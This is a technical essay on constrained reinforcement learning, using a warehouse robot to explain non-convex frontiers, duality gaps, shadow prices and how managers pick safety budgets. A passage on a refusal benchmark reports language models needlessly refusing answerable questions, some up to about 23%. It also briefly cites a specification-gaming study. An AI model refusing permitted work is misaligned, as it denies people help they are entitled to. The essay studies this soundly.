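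Limits on bad episodes are a third source of non-convexity. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, but the probability that a shift goes badly isn't a function of the occupancy measure. For example, running C on three shifts in eight has the same occupancy measure as driving fast on three-eighths of the steps near the stations in every shift. If contacts on different steps are independent, about 20% of shifts have ten or more contacts under the first method, and about 3% under the second. The linear programme that made λ a price therefore no longer describes the problem. Choosing a policy at random at the start of each shift still fills any dent in the frontier, because the probability of a bad shift under the mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' probabilities.

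Mixing policies can do worse than using a single policy when the limit is on the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Suppose B always makes exactly 2 contacts, E exactly 5 and C exactly 10, and the warehouse limits the average over the worst tenth of shifts to 5. If C runs on a fraction q of shifts and B on the rest, with q at most one-tenth, every C shift falls in the worst tenth and the average there is 2 + 80q. The limit therefore allows q = 0.0375, and the mixture delivers 70.75 parcels, while E meets the same limit and delivers 74.

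One-time design choices can also make the frontier non-concave. Suppose the warehouse must choose between its original robot and a padded one. The padded robot reaches 80 deliveries at 4 contacts and gains nothing from a looser budget. The original robot, with mixtures, reaches 80 only at 6 contacts and 90 at 10. The warehouse's best result is therefore flat from 4 to 6 contacts and then rises again. Each robot has a concave frontier, but the better of two concave curves need not be concave. The same can happen with two sizes of language model or two sensors.

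### The zero-duality-gap theorem

A well-known theorem in constrained reinforcement learning rules out these dents. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best penalised value equals the best return within the limits, even though neither return nor cost is a concave or convex function of the policy. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent can use any randomised policy, and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). It shows that v(d), which the paper calls the perturbation function, is concave because the set of occupancy measures is convex. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem then gives a duality gap of zero.

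The robot restricted to single policies breaks the last assumption. A budget of zero contacts, where λ has no upper limit, breaks Slater's condition.

Real agents use neural networks, which cannot represent every randomised policy. Paternain and colleagues call a network *ε-universal* if, for every policy, some setting of its parameters gives action probabilities that differ from the policy's by a total of at most ε in every state. They prove that the occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. We can make the duality gap as small as we like by using a network with a small enough ε.

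We can turn this lemma into a bound on the gap. Suppose a network can imitate any policy with an error of at most e_r in return and e_c in cost. Take the best policy for the slightly stricter budget d − e_c and let the network imitate it. The imitation costs at most d. By the earlier bound on tightening, its return is below v(d) by at most

e_r + λ*(d − e_c) × e_c.

The penalised value over networks can't exceed v(d), so the duality gap is at most the network's imitation error in reward plus the shadow price times its imitation error in cost. If the robot's network could imitate every policy to within 1 delivery and 0.1 contacts, the gap at a budget of 5 would be at most 1 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 1.25 deliveries.

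For long tasks, though, the lemma requires a very accurate network. With γ = 0.99, a network with ε = 0.01 can have an occupancy error of 1, out of a possible 2. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.1, which still allows an error in return of up to 10% of the largest return the reward bound permits. The network must also be able to approximate randomised policies, so the theorem doesn't cover a network that outputs one speed plus a little noise. An engineer who cites the theorem to justify reading λ as a price should be able to say that the network can randomise between quite different actions.

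Even when the gap is zero, λ* may not lead to a policy that meets the budget. Two years later, the same four researchers illustrated this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. The right policy chooses between its two available moves with equal probability and spends a third of its time in each place. With a weight of 1 on each region, a step in any of the three places earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including one that stays in a single region forever. The right policy is not optimal under any other pair of weights. The warehouse robot has the same problem at λ = 2.5, where B and C tie and the penalised objective does not favour the combination that makes 5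 contacts.

### Evidence from learned systems

A fixed-multiplier sweep with exact optimisation returns only supported points, and a curve through supported points is concave. The second steep stretch in Hopper's measured curve therefore can't be a non-concave part of the frontier that the sweep traced. It probably comes from imperfect training, smoothing and noise. Rescaling may also contribute. If the training code divides the reward and cost parts of the update by spreads that change with the policy, a constant λ in the settings file doesn't give a constant weight, and the agent could settle at points that no constant weight would select.

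We can check for imperfect training without any new runs. After converting λ into units of return per unit of cost, we score every policy from the sweep at every λ in the sweep. If a run at λ = 2 returned policy E, which scores 64, and policy C from another run scores 70 at the same λ, then the first run stopped at least 6 short of its optimum. Any policy below a straight line between two others will score lower than at least one of them at whatever λ produced it.

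Averaging over training runs can also hide a dent. Near λ = 2.5, half the warehouse's runs might end at B and half at C. Their average, 80 deliveries at 6 contacts, is on the frontier with mixtures, but no run produced that policy, and the best single policy at a budget of 6 makes 74 deliveries. Spoor and colleagues averaged ten seeds per point before smoothing, so their curves don't show whether a single agent reaches the points between the clusters. A scatter plot with one dot per seed would show this.

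Researchers who know the true frontier in advance can check directly for non-convex regions. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared fixed linear weights with two alternatives on small grid-like problems. The linear weights had difficulty finding solutions in the non-convex regions. One of the alternatives, Pareto Q-learning, found most of them. It keeps a set of undominated outcomes for each action instead of a single score.

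*Green SARC* (Besanson, June 2026) gives a less clear result. It studies two methods for software agents that have a limited budget of tokens. Under the first, a penalty, an agent takes an action only if its value exceeds λ times its cost. The second is a gate that forecasts each action's cost and blocks the action if the forecast exceeds the remaining budget. The main workload simulates 400 products, each handled by an agent that takes ten steps, and calls no real language model.

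As λ changed, agents under the penalty jumped between two outcomes: they either completed little and stayed within budget, or completed everything and exceeded it in every run. Besanson calls this frontier "essentially bimodal" and reports that no intermediate λ tracked the budget. The paper attributes this to "budget-blindness", because the penalty applies the same threshold to every action however much of the budget remains.

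The gate's results suggest another reason for the jump. The gate completed 49% of the tasks with a budget of 1.5 million tokens and 97% with 3 million. That is about a third of the tasks per million tokens at both budgets, so this part of the frontier is almost a straight line. On a straight line, a single λ is right for every budget, a slightly higher one selects one end, and a slightly lower one selects the other. The jump would then be the same as the robot's jump from B to C at 2.5, with no dent needed to explain it. Budget-blindness still contributes, since a rule that used the remaining budget would stop partway along the line.

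A replay of real requests to a commercial service shows how a measured frontier can have a dent that the underlying problem does not. The gate completed 14% of tasks with half the baseline token budget and all of them with the full budget. An operator who picked half the tasks at random could have completed all of those with half the tokens, on average. The gate did worse because it admitted actions in order of arrival and used tokens on tasks it never finished.

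In a separate simulation with random costs, Besanson also tuned λ so that average spending matched the budget. Spending under this penalty still exceeded the budget in 91.5% of runs, while the gate used 99.9% of the budget and never exceeded it. This matters when a limit must hold in every run, but a budget on expected cost allows individual runs to go over. If average spending had equalled the budget, the remaining runs would have had to fall short by about eleven times as much, on average, as the others overshot. The match was probably only approximate, so the 91.5% figure may overstate how often a well-tuned penalty exceeds the budget.

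### Filling the dent with mixtures

If the operator accepts mixtures, the dent disappears. At a budget of 5, running C on three shifts in eight and B on the others delivers 77.5 parcels, 3.5 more than E. Roijers and colleagues show that mixing neighbouring supported policies always does at least as well as any policy in a dent. The duality gap is therefore the return an operator gives up by not mixing, which for the warehouse is about 4.5% of deliveries.

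The price also keeps its meaning, since tightening the budget by one contact again loses exactly 2.5 deliveries.

But 5 contacts is only the average across shifts. A random number decides whether staff work a C shift, with 10 expected contacts, or a B shift, with 2, whereas E exposes everybody to 5. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's medical treatment by flipping a coin may be unethical. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that leaving part of a decision to a random number generator is hard to explain to practitioners. The same objection applies to a company that randomly gives some chatbot users a stricter model and others a looser one.

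A milder way to mix policies is to alternate them on a fixed rota instead of choosing by coin flip. Roijers and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Always taking the third action is an unsupported choice, and alternating between the first two beats it on both objectives whenever γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, alternating earns about 15.8 and 14.2, compared with 10 and 10. A rota removes the chance element but still gives some staff the riskier shifts.

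Luo and Pappas's result implies that the robot can instead randomise within each shift, and only near the packing stations. Every shift then has 5 expected contacts, so nobody gets a dangerous shift. However, a robot whose speed changes unpredictably may be unpleasant to work beside.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multiplier λ to set the schedule. They train one policy that takes λ as an input and is optimal for each value. They keep applying the usual update to λ while the trained robot is working, so the policy gives cost more weight whenever recent cost exceeds the budget. They prove that the long-run average costs meet their limits with probability one. The average reward is below the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of λ and B is the largest possible distance between a step's cost and its limit.

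If we treat each warehouse shift as one step, with η = 0.1 and costs within 5 of the budget, the loss is at most 1.25 deliveries. The robot would follow the eight-round cycle described earlier, with three C shifts and five B shifts, and lose nothing on average. λ oscillates around 2.5, so its long-run average is a usable price for the mixed frontier. The method doesn't help an operator who rejects mixing, because it never runs E.

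### Solving for the budget directly

A budget sweep can find unsupported points such as E, which is by definition the best single policy with at most 5 contacts. But the usual training methods won't find E, because they solve the constrained problem through the penalised one. At a budget of 5, they push λ back and forth across 2.5 while the robot alternates between C and B. A budget sweep with these methods therefore misses the same points as a fixed-multiplier sweep.

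If there are only a few trained policies, the operator can choose the one with the highest return among those within budget and leave λ out of it. This also works for policies saved partway through training. For larger problems, one remedy is the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared penalty for missing the budget. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

J_R − λ (J_C − d) − (ρ/2)(J_C − d)²,

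where ρ is a positive constant. At d = 5 and λ = 2.5, policy B scores 77.5 − 4.5ρ, C scores 77.5 − 12.5ρ and E scores 74. If ρ is above about 0.78, E wins. (This form also penalises unused budget. The version for inequality limits ignores most of it and gives the same threshold here.)

This method's λ isn't a reliable price. With ρ = 1, any λ from 0.7 to 2.8 selects E, and once the robot makes exactly 5 contacts, the update stops changing λ. The price of tightening the budget by one contact is 4 and the price of loosening it by one is 0, and no λ in that range matches either. On a smooth frontier, λ settles at the local slope, even inside a dent, if ρ is larger than the frontier's curvature at the budget. That slope is the right price for small changes to the budget, but it no longer bounds the effect of larger ones, because the bound requires a line that never falls below the frontier.

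PID control has a similar effect, often without the user knowing it. The gradient of the augmented objective weights cost by λ + ρ(J_C − d), where λ is the accumulated term and ρ(J_C − d) is a proportional term. So an agent with a large enough proportional term can settle inside a dent that plain dual ascent would jump across. Spoor and colleagues used a proportional setting of 0.0001, in rescaled units, which is probably too small to have this effect.

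Whatever method finds the policies, the most accurate way to report prices on a single-policy frontier is as a list of steps. For the warehouse at a budget of 5 contacts, tightening the budget to at least 2 but below 5 loses 4 deliveries, while loosening it gains nothing until 10, where it gains 16. Dividing these changes by the number of contacts would suggest a gradual trade-off that the warehouse can't make.

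### Chebyshev objectives

The *Chebyshev* (or Tchebycheff) objective replaces the weighted sum with a weighted distance from an ideal point. For the warehouse, the ideal point might be 90 deliveries and no contacts. The agent minimises the larger of two numbers, the shortfall in deliveries and w times the number of contacts. The shortfalls are 50 for A, 20 for B, 16 for E and 0 for C. Every frontier policy now has its own range of weights, with C selected when w is below 1.6, E between 1.6 and 4, B between 4 and 25, and A above 25.

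Roijers and colleagues report a proof that every undominated policy is optimal under some Chebyshev weights. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a small example with three permitted treatment rules, all undominated. Linear weights find two of them, and a Chebyshev objective finds all three.

The weight w, however, describes a direction from the ideal point rather than a slope, so it isn't a price and can't show what a looser or tighter budget would change. A price has to come from comparing the policies that the method finds. The meaning of w also depends on where the ideal point is. If the warehouse moved the ideal to 100 deliveries, the range of w that selects E would shift from 1.6–4 to 2.6–6, although no policy had changed. In learning problems, nobody knows the ideal point at the start. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that adapt to different preferences,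 uses the best values seen so far as a moving estimate, so a fixed w refers to different trade-offs at different stages of training.

Training is also harder, because the objective can't be added up step by step. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the ideal point is (3, 3) and two steps earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total equals the ideal point, so it gets a perfect score of 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives about −3. Standard reinforcement learning relies on adding up rewards, so the agent has to keep track of its totals so far.

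The results with learning agents are mixed. *GraphAllocBench* found that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev objective performed most robustly on highly non-convex frontiers. In the grid-like problems mentioned earlier, the agent found diverse solutions with the Chebyshev objective but failed to retain some of them, which left gaps in its frontier. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a related non-linear objective, a smooth maximum, for PPO-style training. It reports that using raw episode returns to make such an objective respond to individual actions adds more noise than PPO's limit on policy changes can control. An operator who needs only one unsupported policy at a known budget will probably find the squared penalty easier to use.

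## How does a person get from a frontier to a budget?

The frontier and its shadow prices describe what the robot can do. A budget also depends on how much somebody minds a contact, and training can't supply that. Kok (1984), in *Tradeoff Information in Interactive Multiobjective Linear Programming Methods*, distinguishes two kinds of trade-off information. *Solution-space trade-offs* come from a model and its constraints and contain no preferences. *Indifference trade-offs* come from a person, who decides how much of one objective would make up for a change in another, regardless of what is feasible.

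A shadow price, such as the robot's 2.5 deliveries per contact at a budget of 5, is a solution-space trade-off. The warehouse's managers and staff have to judge whether avoiding a contact is worth 2.5 deliveries.

### Where the two rates meet

Let m be the number of deliveries a manager would give up to avoid one contact. If m is constant, the manager values a budget of d at v(d) − m × d. Loosening the budget is worthwhile while the shadow price exceeds m, and tightening it is worthwhile while the shadow price is below m. *A Computer Program for Multiobjective Decision Making* (Sakawa, 1980) gives the general condition for smooth problems, which is that the person's own rate equals the trade-off rate at the best solution, so λ* = m. At a corner, m only has to lie between the shadow prices on either side.

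For the warehouse robot, the best budget depends on m, the number of deliveries a manager would give up to avoid a contact. A manager should choose a budget of zero if m is above 15, 2 if it is between 2.5 and 15, and 10 if it is below 2.5. Two managers with m values of 4 and 12 disagree threefold about how bad a contact is, but they should both choose a budget of 2. On a nearly straight frontier, such as the one for PointButton, a small disagreement about m could move the best budget from one end of the range to the other.

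Budgets of 1 and 5 fall in the middle of straight stretches of the frontier. If m is constant, they are best only when it is exactly 15 or 2.5, respectively, and even then other budgets are equally good. A budget of 5 makes more sense if each further contact is worse than the one before. If m is 0.5 × d, so that the fifth contact matters about five times as much as the first, m reaches 2.5 at d = 5 and that budget is best.

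We can also use the condition in reverse. Managers who have already chosen a budget of 5 for their warehouse are acting as if avoiding a contact were worth 2.5 deliveries, and they can ask whether they believe that.

### Scoring an exchange

In 1974, Haimes and Hall proposed the *surrogate worth trade-off method*, which looks for the meeting point without asking anyone for m. Hawkins (2007), in *Decision-maker Trade-offs In Multiple Response Surface Optimization*, describes the original method and a later interactive version by Chankong. With one limit, the interactive version has five steps:

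1. Choose one objective to optimise and put a limit on the other. Kok recommends optimising the dominant objective or one in familiar units, which for the warehouse would be deliveries.
2. Solve the problem at the current budget and record the return, the cost and the multiplier.
3. Describe the current outcome to the manager, offer the exchange that the multiplier implies, and ask for a score. At a budget of 1, the question would be: "The robot makes 55 deliveries and 1 contact per shift. How much would you like 15 more deliveries in return for one more contact?" The answer is a whole number from −10 (a strong wish for the opposite exchange) to 10 (a strong wish for this one).
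4. Change the budget by α × score × current cost, where α is a small step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score is zero.

A score of zero means that the manager's rate equals the price. Other scores have no units, so two managers with the same rate might answer 4 and 9. The difference would change the speed of the search but not its direction. If the multiplier is zero, as it is at a budget of 12, the manager would get nothing in return for a contact under the trade in the question. Hawkins then changes the limit slightly and solves again, so that the multiplier becomes positive.

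Suppose the manager's rate is 6 deliveries per contact, and the manager gives a score of 8 when the price is 15 and −5 when it is 2.5. Starting at a budget of 1 with α = 0.1, the search moves to 1.8, 3.24, 1.62, 2.92 and 1.46. It keeps jumping over the best budget, 2, and the score is never zero because no straight stretch of the frontier has a price of 6. Even at exactly 2 contacts, where any multiplier from 2.5 to 15 is optimal, the score would be zero only by luck. Hawkins shrinks the step in every round, which makes the jumps smaller but does not produce a zero score.

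The remedy is to ask the manager at each budget whether the extra deliveries are worth one more contact, and whether avoiding one contact is worth the deliveries lost. At a budget of 2, the manager turns down an extra contact for 2.5 more deliveries and also refuses to give up 15 deliveries to avoid one, so the search can stop there.

Hawkins tried a simplified version of the method on five published engineering problems, and a single scenario took between 1 and 13 rounds. Those problems have formulas that a spreadsheet can solve in moments, but a robot would need new training in every round. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues needed, 13 rounds with ten seeds each would use about 3,000 core-hours, and the manager would have to wait between questions. A single policy that accepts any budget would avoid the wait.

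The original method avoids it too. An analyst solves the problem at many budgets, then uses regression on the scores to estimate the best solution. This suits reinforcement learning, but it needs enough budgets to reveal the corners. If the analyst solved the problem only at budgets of 1 and 5 contacts and drew a straight line through the scores of 8 and −5, the line would reach zero at about 3.5 contacts. For a manager whose rate is 6, that budget is worth about 5 deliveries per shift less than a budget of 2.

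### Rates or whole alternatives

Later versions changed the question. Hawkins adopts Tarvainen's suggestion of a scale from −2 to 2, because people find it easier to stay consistent with five possible answers than with 21.

Sakawa asks the manager for the rate itself. An analyst fixes a small change in contacts and varies the change in deliveries until the manager is indifferent to the trade. The procedure stops when this rate is close enough to the multiplier. The change in contacts has to be small enough for the rate to stay roughly constant but large enough to mean something to the manager. One contact fewer per shift is easy to imagine, but it is half of a budget of 2. A change of 0.01 contacts is small enough, but few people would have a view on how many deliveries it is worth.

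With three or more objectives, Sakawa also checks that the answers are consistent. If a manager would trade 6 deliveries for one contact, and one contact for 3 kilowatt-hours of battery charge, the manager should trade 2 deliveries for 1 kilowatt-hour. If the inconsistency exceeds a set tolerance, the analyst explains it and asks again.

Sakawa criticises the interactive surrogate worth method for asking people to judge several trial solutions in every round to set the step size. He thinks people find this very difficult because they don't know the formula for their own preferences. His own method fits a formula to the rates people state and uses it to choose the step size. But it needs numerical rates, while the older method needs only scores, and Sakawa himself questions whether people can give precise and consistent rates throughout a search.

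Kok, citing work by Zionts and Wallenius, reports that decision-makers seem to prefer comparing whole solutions to comparing trade-offs. Several methods in his review work this way. In one, by Steuer, the person picks the best from a set of well-spread solutions, usually 5 to 10, and the method then generates a new set closer to that choice.

Another, *interactive multiple-goal programming*, tightens one limit at a time. For the robot, it might start from the loosest case, which allows up to 10 contacts and at most 90 deliveries. The manager asks for at most 5 contacts, which lowers the maximum to 77.5 deliveries. If that loss is acceptable, the manager might ask for 2 contacts (70 deliveries) and then 1 (55 deliveries). A manager with a rate of 6 would accept the first two cuts and reject the third, without ever having to think about the rate.

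Whole alternatives also remain accurate on a non-convex frontier, where a single rate can be wrong in both directions. But a person can choose only from the alternatives listed. If the list contains budgets of 0, 5 and 10 contacts, the manager who would give up 6 deliveries to avoid a contact will pick 5, although 2 would be much better. The shadow price at a budget of 5 is only 2.5 deliveries per contact avoided, so the next list should contain tighter budgets. A sensible procedure therefore uses shadow prices to decide which alternatives to show and lets people choose between them.

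### Letting a rule relax the limit

Some methods adjust the budget during training without asking anybody. *Resilient constrained learning* starts from a nominal limit and adds a charge for relaxing it. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, apply it to forecasting, and Ding, Huan and Ribeiro have developed a version for reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, the method chooses the relaxation u ≥ 0 that maximises

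v(d₀ + u) − h(u),

where d₀ is the nominal budget and h is a convex relaxation cost. At the best u, the marginal gain in return equals the marginal relaxation cost, so the shadow price at the relaxed budget is h′(u).

A common choice is h(u) = (β/2)u². The relaxation is then λ/β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives. An algorithm can therefore read the relaxation off the current multiplier while it trains. If the warehouse starts with a limit of 1 contact, the result depends on β:

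| β | Final budget | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The marginal relaxation cost, β × u, is an indifference trade-off measured in deliveries per contact. Whoever sets β makes the same judgement that a manager makes in the surrogate worth method. A β of 5 means that the first extra contact should bring in at least 5 deliveries at the margin. An engineer who picks β because training runs smoothly may never notice making that judgement.

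Because h is quadratic, a very small relaxation adds almost no penalty, so the method loosens every limit that has a positive shadow price. A limit of 1 that the warehouse had taken from injury records would become 1.5 even with β = 30. If h were m × u, the method would loosen a limit only if its shadow price exceeded m. The method also never tightens a limit, because u cannot be negative. A warehouse that started with a limit of 10 contacts would keep it, whatever β was.

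The method suits Hounie and colleagues' problem. They limit a forecasting model's average error at each future time step, and nobody knows beforehand which limits a model can meet. Relaxing an impossible limit here harms nobody. They still had to choose a starting limit, so they tried six values and reported results for the one that performed best.

### Keeping a share of the return

A simpler kind of rule keeps return above some fraction of what the agent would get without a penalty. Kwon and colleagues use such a rule to set an upper bound on the multiplier λ, which their agents adjust after training. They ran the agents on training tasks with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest one up to which return stayed above 75% of its level at λ = 0. The bound was 1 in a simulated dark room, 10 in two of the other environments and 30 in the remaining two.

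This rule only caps the multiplier, to stop the extra penalty from destroying performance. It does not set the budget, which each test draws at random from a range. The network receives its remaining budget as an input even at λ = 0, so the comparison point is not an agent without safety limits.

Kwon and colleagues also chose a fixed multiplier to compare with the adaptive one. Among the values below the cap whose return was not clearly lower than at λ = 0, they picked the one with the lowest violation rate, the share of episodes that exceeded the budget. No value qualified in the CarGoal environment, so they took the one whose return came closest. In CarGoal and PointGoal, the violation rate sometimes rose as the multiplier grew, so a search that stopped at the first improvement could have picked a poor value.

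A budget set by the 75% rule would take no account of harm. The warehouse robot can make at most 90 deliveries, so the rule would require 67.5, which the robot reaches at a budget of about 1.8 contacts per shift. In the crowded packing hall described earlier, the same robot makes ten times as many contacts for the same number of deliveries, so the rule would allow about 18.

The fraction is also a value judgement. Requiring 90% instead of 75% would raise the warehouse's budget from 1.8 contacts to 6.4. The zero point of the reward is a value judgement too. If the warehouse also counted 60 parcels that a conveyor moves each shift whatever the robot does, three-quarters of the new total of 150 would be 112.5, and the robot would need to move only 52.5. The budget would fall to about 0.8 contacts, although neither the robot nor the danger had changed.

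A rule based on outcomes would avoid some of these problems. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simulated cleaning task whose reward signal deliberately differs from the true goal, and derives an identity that converts a hard cap on the cost signal into a guaranteed bound on true performance. With such an identity, a designer could decide how much true performance is necessary and work back to the cap. But the identity is specific to that task, and most designers have no equivalent.

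### Fixing a price instead of a budget

If people can state m, they could give it to the training algorithm as a fixed λ and leave out the budget. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., October 2026), a test of language models, does something similar when it scores refusals. It has 15,000 questions. A model should answer half of them and decline the other half, for example because the question lacks necessary information. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an unnecessary refusal loses C_R points, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on how harmful the error would be.

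Lei and colleagues derive C_R from a budget. They assume that each unnecessary refusal sends the user to customer support, which can handle only a limited number of requests. Maximising the score within that limit is a linear programme, so replacing the limit with a multiplier gives the same best score. That multiplier is C_R, the shadow price of one more unnecessary refusal.

In the main results, however, Lei and colleagues set C_R to 2, which they describe as a value for the evaluator to select, rather than deriving it from the price of a support desk. For errors, language models compared the questions by how much harm a wrong answer would do. This fixed the ratios between the error costs, and Lei and colleagues then set the median cost to 2. They cite research in which people weighed monetary losses about twice as heavily as gains. These choices make an unnecessary refusal exactly as bad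 as a median error.

These numbers have direct consequences for how a model should behave. Lei and colleagues show that a model should answer an answerable question only if its probability of being right is at least

(L − C_R)/(1 + L).

One answerable question in the benchmark, about when evidence counts as hearsay, has an error cost of 4.77. A model should answer it only if it is at least 48% sure when C_R = 2, or at least 13% sure when C_R = 4. For answerable questions with an error cost of 2 or less, the threshold at C_R = 2 is zero or negative, so the model should answer however unsure it is.

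Lei and colleagues rescored 20 models with the penalty for refusing, C_R, set at values from 0 to 64. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift more at 8, and was substantially different from 16 upwards. Cautious models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked near the top when there was no penalty and fell as it rose, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which answers more readily, moved up. An evaluator therefore needs only a rough estimate of C_R, good enough to tell whether it is nearer 2 or 16.

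A price leads to a particular budget only if the system responds to it optimally. The 20 models were not given C_R, and their numbers of unnecessary refusals differed widely. Based on the published rates, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused about 1,700 of the 7,500 answerable questions and GPT-5.6 Sol about 200. At C_R = 2, Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first and GPT-5.6 Sol fourteenth. A company whose support desk could handle only 500 referrals from such a set of questions would have to rule out the top-ranked model.

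The other main difference between prices and budgets is that an error in the model changes the harm when the price is fixed and the output when the budget is fixed. For the warehouse robot, a price of 6 deliveries per contact and a budget of 2 contacts both select policy B. Suppose again that the aisles are twice as risky as in the simulator, so that B makes 4 contacts. With the fixed price, B is still the best policy, and the warehouse gets its 70 deliveries with twice the contacts. With the fixed budget, a retrained robot would make 2 contacts and 55 deliveries.

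A fixed price is reasonable for a cost that the operator can pay, such as an extra support request. A budget is better when the harm falls on other people or becomes much worse beyond some level. If several departments each have their own frontier, a common price, unlike separate budgets, moves contacts to where they bring the most deliveries. Staff in a department with many contacts may not consider the extra deliveries a good reason for them.

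### A report sheet

The person who chooses a budget usually didn't train the system, so they need the information in a form they can use. Kok concluded that the interactive methods he examined generally showed people only part of the trade-off information available from the calculations. Reports on trained policies often leave out even more. The sheet below covers four possible budgets for the warehouse robot.

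The example assumes 400 simulated test shifts for each policy, with sample averages equal to the true values. At budgets of 1 and 5, the robot randomises its speed within each shift. Deliveries and contacts occur independently from step to step. The prices come from comparing policies A, B and C, and the ± figures are 95% intervals.

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
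| Deliveries per shift | 55 ± 0.7 | 70 ± 0.7 | 77.5 ± 0.8 | 90 ± 0.8 |
| Contacts per shift | 1 ± 0.1 | 2 ± 0.1 | 5 ± 0.2 | 10 ± 0.3 |
| Shifts with more contacts than the budget | 26% | 32% | 38% | 42% |
| Contacts above the budget, averaged over all shifts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Deliveries lost per contact removed | 15 ± 1.1, down to 0 contacts | 15 ± 1.1, down to 0 contacts | 2.5 ± 0.2, down to 2 contacts | 2.5 ± 0.2, down to 2 contacts |
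| Deliveries gained per contact added | 15 ± 1.1, up to 2 contacts | 2.5 ± 0.2, up to 10 contacts | 2.5 ± 0.2, up to 10 contacts | 0 |
| Deliveries that avoiding a contact must be worth for this budget to be best | 15 | 2.5 to 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 or less |

The third and fourth rows are included because an average can hide bad shifts. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting both how often a method exceeds its budget and by how much, since a method can do better on one measure but not the other. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes and the comparison method in 36%. But the average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because each violation under their method was about twice as large. In the warehouse, a manager who reads "budget: 2 contacts" may not expect about a third of shifts to have 3 or more. Contacts are likely to come in clusters,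 in which case the independent-step calculation gives the wrong percentages, so a real sheet should use measured ones.

Rates per shift are easier to judge as yearly totals. Over 250 shifts a year, tightening the budget from 5 contacts per shift to 4 would avoid 250 contacts and lose 625 deliveries. If the contacts are light bumps against a padded robot, few managers would make that exchange. If one in 250 causes an injury, the manager is choosing between 625 late parcels and one injured person, which is much clearer than a multiplier of 2.5 deliveries per contact.

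The test conditions belong on the same sheet. For the robot, they should include:

- the definition of a contact, and whether the sensors detect all of them;
- the number of steps in a shift and the number of people near the packing stations;
- how the robot mixes speeds, and whether staff have accepted that;
- the number of training runs behind each figure;
- results in altered conditions.

The intervals in the table cover only the randomness of the test shifts. For a learned policy, they should also cover the spread between training runs, which can be many times larger. A change in conditions can matter even more, since the shadow price at a budget of 5 halves in the busier packing hall considered earlier.

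### The same sheet for a language model

A developer could include a similar sheet in a system card, the document it publishes to describe how it tested a new model. For UtilityBench's questions, the cost might be the share of unanswerable questions the model answers, and the loss in usefulness the share of answerable questions it refuses. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 8% of the unanswerable questions and refused about 23% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 38% and refused about 3%.

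These two points lie on different curves. They don't show how many answerable questions GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse if its developer made it as cautious as Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a buyer can't tell which model would be better at a given level of caution. A developer could measure much of each curve without retraining the model. In the method Lei and colleagues describe, the developer ranks responses by the model's confidence in them, keeps the most confident ones, replaces the rest with refusals, and varies the number kept.

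Their main comparison records only whether a model answered or refused. It does not use this option, partly because developers don't expose the internal confidence of many commercial models. The benchmark then summarizes the resulting curve by the area beneath it. When Lei and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence, the area score rose by 2.9 to 6.5 points out of 100, so the stated confidence helped identify which answers to keep. The area is convenient for ranking models, but someone choosing a limit on unsupported answers needs the curve itself, with the number of unnecessary refusals at each limit.

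## Do people choose better when they see the frontier?

A report sheet that shows several budgets side by side is based on the assumption that a manager who sees the alternatives will choose a better budget than one who sees a single compliant policy. Nobody seems to have published a test of this assumption with a safety-constrained reinforcement learning system. The closest experiments come from cancer treatment, where clinicians choose radiation doses by moving along a computed frontier.

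### What counts as a better choice

The most direct way to measure whether people choose better is to compare their choices with their own values. Suppose a warehouse manager says, before seeing any frontier, that avoiding a contact is worth 6 deliveries. At that value the best budget is 2 contacts, and a manager who picks 5 loses the equivalent of 10.5 deliveries per shift. An experiment could check whether people who saw the frontier lose less, on average, than people who didn't.

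This only works if the manager's rate exists before the choice. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys tools that help people choose among computed trade-offs. It cites psychological research suggesting that people often form their preferences as they choose, and that context affects the result. If the manager's rate moves from 6 to 3 after seeing the curve, we can't easily tell whether the manager learned from the curve or was swayed by it. Asking the manager again a month later, without the curve, would help a little.

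Another measure counts dominated choices, such as picking policy D when B makes more deliveries with fewer contacts. But a menu drawn from the frontier contains no dominated options, so a low count may reflect the software more than the user's judgment. Time taken and later satisfaction are easy to record, although people may like a tool because it gives them control, regardless of how it affects their choices.

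Agreement between judges is harder to interpret, because managers whose rates are 1 and 20 deliveries per contact ought to choose different budgets. *Testing the Potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado Water Managers* (Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling, 2019) describes a workshop where managers worked directly with computed trade-offs between water plans. Their preferences diverged as they received more trade-off information. That is a bad result if the aim is agreement, but it may be a good one if the managers really had different priorities.

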